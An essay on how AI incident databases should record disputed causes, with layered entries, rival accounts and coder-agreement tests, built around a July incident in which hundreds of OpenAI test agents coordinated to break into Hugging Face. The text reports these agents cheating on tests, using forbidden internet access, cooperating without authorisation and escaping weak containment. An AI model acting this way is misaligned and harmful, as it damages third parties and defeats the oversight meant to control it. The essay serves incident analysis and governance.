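Finally, every count needs a denominator or a statement that none exists. Aviation has a good one because airlines record how far they carry people. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no equivalent unit. A question to a chatbot and a week of work by an agent are both uses of AI, but they create very different opportunities for harm, so editors would need a separate denominator for each kind of system.

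Companies hold most of the figures on use, and may refuse to share them or share only those that make their products look safest. A bad denominator can also be worse than none, as the dispute over Tesla's crash rates showed. If editors can't get a reliable one, they should write "we do not know how much these systems were used" beside the chart. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating counts as safety rates, but only near the end of a long guide. Putting the warning on every chart would make people less likely to quote the charts, which is a drawback for a database that depends on public attention.

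## Writing a database entry that keeps rival explanations visible

Editors have to describe each incident they include, and most descriptions imply a cause. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the July break-in, and a language model wrote the text of both. The entry dated 21 July gives the cause as a "malfunction during testing". The other, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), gives it as "direct misuse and malfunction", and dates the escape to 22 July, nine days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

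If an AI system malfunctioned, its developer should repair it, but if somebody misused it, the developer should change who can use it and how. When a database puts these two explanations in separate entries, a reader who finds only one will not learn that anyone disputes the cause. It would be more useful to write one entry that gives the facts and then lists the rival explanations, with the evidence for each.

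### How existing schemes record a cause

The AI Incident Database files all its reports of an event under one number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), an early paper on the database, explained that people often disagree about how to describe an incident fairly, so collecting varied reports preserves several viewpoints. At first the incidents had no titles, partly because the companies and nonprofits involved would have struggled to agree on them.

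Database entries now have titles, but the editors still word them cautiously. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the entry for the July break-in, uses "reportedly" in its title and "alleged" for the companies' roles. It labels the companies' statements as responses and includes dated editor's notes and a link to earlier versions. An older copy of AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym*, a page about the test, shows three reports under Incident 1604, and the entry now has 12.

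Those 12 reports do not include METR's review or OpenAI's technical report, which contain the most detailed evidence about the agents' reasoning. The short description at the top still follows OpenAI's July announcement, in which the agents were seeking test solutions, and doesn't mention the scorer. Even with a complete set of reports, readers would have to work out where the reports disagree.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to label the causes of incidents in the database. An annotator records the system's goal (such as translation), its methods (such as a type of neural network) and the technical causes of its failure. For each label, the annotator highlights the supporting passage, writes down the reasoning and marks the label "known" or "potential", so readers can see which labels are informed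 guesses. Annotators can name several causes for the same incident. In a first batch of 41 incidents, they marked slightly over half of the labels as potential and named an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident.

When reports lack technical detail, annotators look up older incidents in which a system had the same goal and consider the causes recorded there. This works for familiar failures, but few earlier incidents resembled an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents. It can also lead later annotators to repeat an early annotator's favourite explanation. The scheme covers only technical causes, so annotators can't use it to record OpenAI's decision to resume its tests. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, including AI governance.

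*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reported that by 2024 editors had applied these labels to only 188 of more than 750 incidents. The paper acknowledged that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty about causes. It added that some of this uncertainty may be unavoidable, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

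Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that nobody has applied any of the database's labelling schemes to all its incidents. They see no harm in several schemes, since one can classify why an incident happened and another what damage it did. They consider conflicting legal definitions a bigger problem, because those determine what companies must report.

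The OECD has also published a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible questions to 29, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory question is how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include "direct cause", which covers a malfunction, and "human error", which covers an operator's poor configuration or inadequate monitoring. A person can tick several options, so for the July break-in an AI safety researcher could tick "direct cause", a security engineer "human error", and a third person both.

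Submitters must also state their affiliation on the form, including whether they work for the system's developer. This is useful because it reveals an obvious prior commitment. But submitters are not asked what evidence supports each box or who would dispute it.

Forms also differ in when they collect the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template initially collects only the likely cause and leaves the definitive one for a final report, while the OECD's collects detailed categories from the start. The Commission's approach suits disputed incidents better. Someone filling in the OECD's form on 21 July would have had only OpenAI's preliminary account of the agents' aim.

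### Proposals for incidents involving agents

An agent may take thousands of steps before it does any harm, so researchers have proposed recording more about what led to the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The paper uses this term without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

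They treat each possible cause as a hypothesis and list the information an investigator would need to test it. Their example is a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that a malicious email could make Copilot leak private data. The public evidence could not establish whether Copilot had mistaken the commands hidden in the email for its user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which happened. METR could read this kind of reasoning for the July agents.

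Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, tools, level of autonomy and messages to other agents. They note that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may not be long enough if an attack develops slowly. They also warn that there may be "no single truth of what happened", because people and agents interact in complex ways. That is too pessimistic about logged actions, since an agent either sent a message or did not, but it is more plausible for questions such as whose failure mattered most.

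*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), published in September, offers a practical way to handle such disputes. It contains 487 records of events involving agents, each with a quotation from a source. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether the agent acted, was the target, or produced something that a person then acted on, and they flagged 113 records where this was debatable. They judged that the agent had acted in 380 records, 33% of which involved real harm. That figure could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are resolved, so readers can see how much the disagreement matters.

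*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, requires coders to support each label with exact words copied from a source. If no words support any label, the coder must write "unknown" or "unclear". These rules keep coders from guessing, but a coder could still quote a journalist's guess. A database therefore needs to record who made each causal claim as well as the words they used.

### An entry in five layers

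An entry could combine these ideas in five layers. The first would list the events, each with a date and a source, and the second would record what people knew beforehand. The third would give the causal accounts, each with its author, the author's interest, the evidence for it and a finding that would refute it. The fourth would list the unresolved questions, and the fifth would record changes to the entry with their dates.

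The tables below fill in the layers for the July break-in. The facts come mainly from METR, OpenAI's post of 26 August and OpenAI's technical report. One item comes from a New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's entry. The article reported that two employees had raised concerns with top executives months before the incident and that the executives had ignored them.

| Layer | Contents for the July break-in |
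|---|---|
| Events | 8 July: agents set up a new message board (OpenAI, METR). 11–13 July: about 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face (METR). 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible (OpenAI) |
| Known beforehand | Months earlier: two employees warn executives about security (New York Times). Late May: a team notices an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access (OpenAI). 27 June: staff trace an alert to the test and advise that it need not stop (OpenAI) |
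| Unresolved questions | What did the people who resumed the tests know about the message board? Would differently trained models have attacked? How much did the search for solutions matter, compared with the wish to understand the scorer? |
| History of changes | 21 July: "attacker unknown" becomes "OpenAI's models". 28 July: "pre-release model" becomes "research prototype". 26 August: METR's finding about the scorer replaces "to obtain test solutions", with a note on OpenAI's different emphasis |

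The causal accounts need a table of their own.

| Causal account | Who gives it, and their interest | Evidence for it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training encouraged cheating and unauthorised cooperation | OpenAI, which has its reputation and legal exposure at stake | Both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model | Models without that training attack just as often in the same set-up |
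| Misbehaviour grows more serious as models improve | Ajeya Cotra, whose employer, METR, studies such dangers | About 1,200 agents used the message board, while earlier documented cheating typically involved one | More capable models with similar training attack less often in the same set-up |
| Neglected security let the agents out | Security executives who spoke to Axios, and whose firms sell security | The tests lacked monitors that OpenAI already used on other projects | Similar agents get through strong isolation, with monitors running and staff responding promptly |
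| Tasks without a known solution drove agents to cheat | OpenAI, with the same interest as above | 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved | Agents organise similar attacks when every task has a known solution |
| Managers failed to act on warnings | Nguyen and colleagues, who argue for holding companies accountable | The warnings from employees and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July | Internal messages show that the people in charge had good reason to think the problems solved |

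These accounts are compatible, so the entry doesn't rank them or name a main cause. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach considers it a weak explanation to blame only the model, because security, tools and context all surround it. A reader who agrees with him can accept several of the entry's rows at once.

Editors could add the labels "known" and "potential", but they would need to label a fact separately from its causal role, because a reader who sees "known" beside the fact could easily take the causal claim as known too. For example, it is known that the tests lacked monitors, which nobody disputes. But the lack of monitors is only a potential cause of the break-in, because staff might have ignored another alert. Similarly, OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, but wrote only that this "may have contributed" to what its agents did in July.

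Investigators can use the last column to decide what to look for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such an experiment could refute the first account in the table or greatly strengthen it.

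The entry should credit Cotra's reading, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), to her alone and not to METR or her fellow investigators. It should also state the limits of a finding alongside it. For example, Hugging Face found no bulk extraction in the logs it reviewed, but Dubach points out that this doesn't mean nothing left its systems.

A statement can also be more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's Clément Delangue as strongly believing there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and a victim has reason to blame the company responsible. But the two companies were working together by then, so an entry should mention both facts.

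### Whether coders with opposed views agree

One way to test the design is to have people with opposed views label the same cases separately, then measure how closely their labels match (inter-coder agreement). Suppose a security engineer and an AI safety researcher each read 100 layered entries and decide whether the main cause in each case was the model's behaviour or the operator's precautions. These labels would be used only for the test and would not appear in the entries.

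The coders give the same label in 70 cases. That sounds respectable, but if each of them had chosen between the two labels by tossing a coin, they would have agreed in about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The coders achieved 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

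Kappa also depends on how often the coders use each label. If each coder blamed the operator in 90 of the 100 cases, they would agree by chance 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They could agree in 88 cases and have a kappa of only 0.33. A database that publishes kappa should also publish the raw agreement and how often each coder used each label.

Recent studies of AI failures have found much higher agreement than 0.4. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four groups by cause. After two raters tried out the rules and resolved their disagreements, a check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. *AgentRx* (2026) reports the same figure for three people who labelled 30 records of agents' work. Cohen's kappa is defined for two coders, so the researchers calculated it for each pair and took the average.

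Coders seem to agree more easily on concrete labels. Two raters in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed on 29 of 30 cases, which the paper attributes to categories that describe observable behaviour. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached an agreement score of 0.85 after five rounds. They agreed more about failures that left concrete traces, such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report, than about failures that required them to judge the agent's thinking. Disputes about AI incidents often concern that kind of judgement. None of these studies deliberately recruited coders with opposed views, so their scores are probably higher than a database's coders would reach on a controversial case.

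The coders also have to work separately, because a reviewer who sees someone else's label may simply accept it. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry but could see the first person's labels, so the team reported no agreement score.

A low score shows that the label depends heavily on who applies it, so nobody should present a count of such labels as a fact about AI. The question may still have a right answer, and both coders may be unbiased, since thin evidence, vague instructions or careless coding can also produce a low score. *Lessons for Editors* reports that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between coders but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences.

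To find out whether opposed views cause the disagreement, researchers can recruit several coders from each side and compare agreement scores for same-side and mixed pairs. If security engineers typically score 0.7 with each other but only 0.4 with AI safety researchers, the coders' views or training probably affect the labels. If every kind of pair scores about 0.4, the problem is more likely to be the label itself or the evidence.

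High agreement does not prove that a label is right. On 22 July, coders on both sides would probably have agreed that the agents were looking for test solutions, because they all had the same announcement from OpenAI.

The layers of an entry should meet different standards of agreement. Coders should agree almost perfectly on when an event happened, who gave each causal account and what evidence that person cited. If they can't, the editors should rewrite the entry. Coders may disagree about which account is strongest, because the entry is meant to show that disagreement.

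### Whether readers end up closer together

Agreement between coders would show that people can use the entries consistently, but not that the entries help readers. To test whether they help, researchers could write about an invented incident, so that nobody has heard of it, and recruit people who are worried about AI and people who are not. Before reading, everyone would estimate how likely several general claims are to be true, such as that AI companies can't reliably contain the agents they test.

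The researchers would then randomly assign people to read either the layered entry or a single narrative of similar length that covers the same events. Half of the narratives should blame the model and half the operator. If they all blamed the same one, they might seem to reduce polarization just by persuading everyone of one cause. Afterwards everyone would estimate the same chances again, instead of reporting how far their views had moved.

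Suppose worried readers begin at 70% on average and unworried readers at 30%, a gap of 40 points. If the gap grows to 46 points among people who read a narrative but stays at 40 among those who read the layered entry, the layers prevented six points of polarization. The actual effect may well be smaller, because Guess and Coppock's experiments suggest that the narratives might not widen the gap at all.

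A smaller gap would not be enough to show that the design works, because readers might drift towards 50% out of confusion. The researchers should add a second invented incident in which the evidence clearly favours one cause. A good entry would move both groups closer to that cause. The researchers could also ask readers to summarise the account they reject, and have people who accept it judge whether the summary is fair.

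None of the studies described here ran this experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone has, so the case for layered entries rests on reasoning rather than evidence about readers. The closest is *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), a classroom study in which students read summaries of ten incidents and chose one to study carefully. They then noted who was partly responsible, who was harmed and how the incident was resolved. Researchers could adapt the exercise by giving two groups of students different versions of the same incident.

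### Weak accounts, editors' time and lobbying

The most serious objection to listing rival accounts is that it can make a weak one look respectable. If an entry gives equal space to an account with strong evidence and one with almost none, readers may conclude that experts are evenly divided. Editors should therefore list an account only if some evidence connects its cause to the event and some possible finding would refute it. They should also say plainly when one account has much better support.

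Editors should also move refuted accounts out of the main table. For example, it was reasonable to list an outside attacker on 16 July, but on 21 July the editors would have moved that account, with the reason, to the history of changes, where readers could still see why people had believed it. Editors might judge an account weak because they disagree with it, so someone from the other side should check the decision. The second incident in the reader experiment would help measure how much undeserved credibility weak accounts still get.

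Layered entries also take a lot of time. They are more work than technical labels, which Pittaras and McGregor noted already take a lot of effort. If each layered entry took six hours, the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July would have required 888 hours, or nearly two full-time editors. Most incidents don't need a layered entry, because nobody disputes their cause. If editors wrote them only for ten important cases in which informed people propose conflicting remedies, the work would take 60 hours.

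Language models could save some of that time by finding dates and quotations, and a program can check whether a quotation appears in its source. A person should still approve the causal accounts. The OECD's two entries for the July break-in show what can happen when a model writes the explanation.

Companies that appear in an entry will try to change it. They have lawyers and communications staff, while a nonprofit database may have a handful of editors. The companies may also have something the editors want, such as access to records. Editors could expect the kind of comments on emphasis and tone that METR received from OpenAI.

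Editors should consider a company's requests for changes, since the company may be the only party that knows a date is wrong. They can correct a fact when the company supplies a source, and publish the request in the change history. If the company objects to an interpretation, it can submit its own account under its own name, with the same word limit as its critics and victims. A company could still threaten to sue, and a small database might give in. The database could at least record that it removed a passage after a legal complaint, unless a court or a settlement prevented it.
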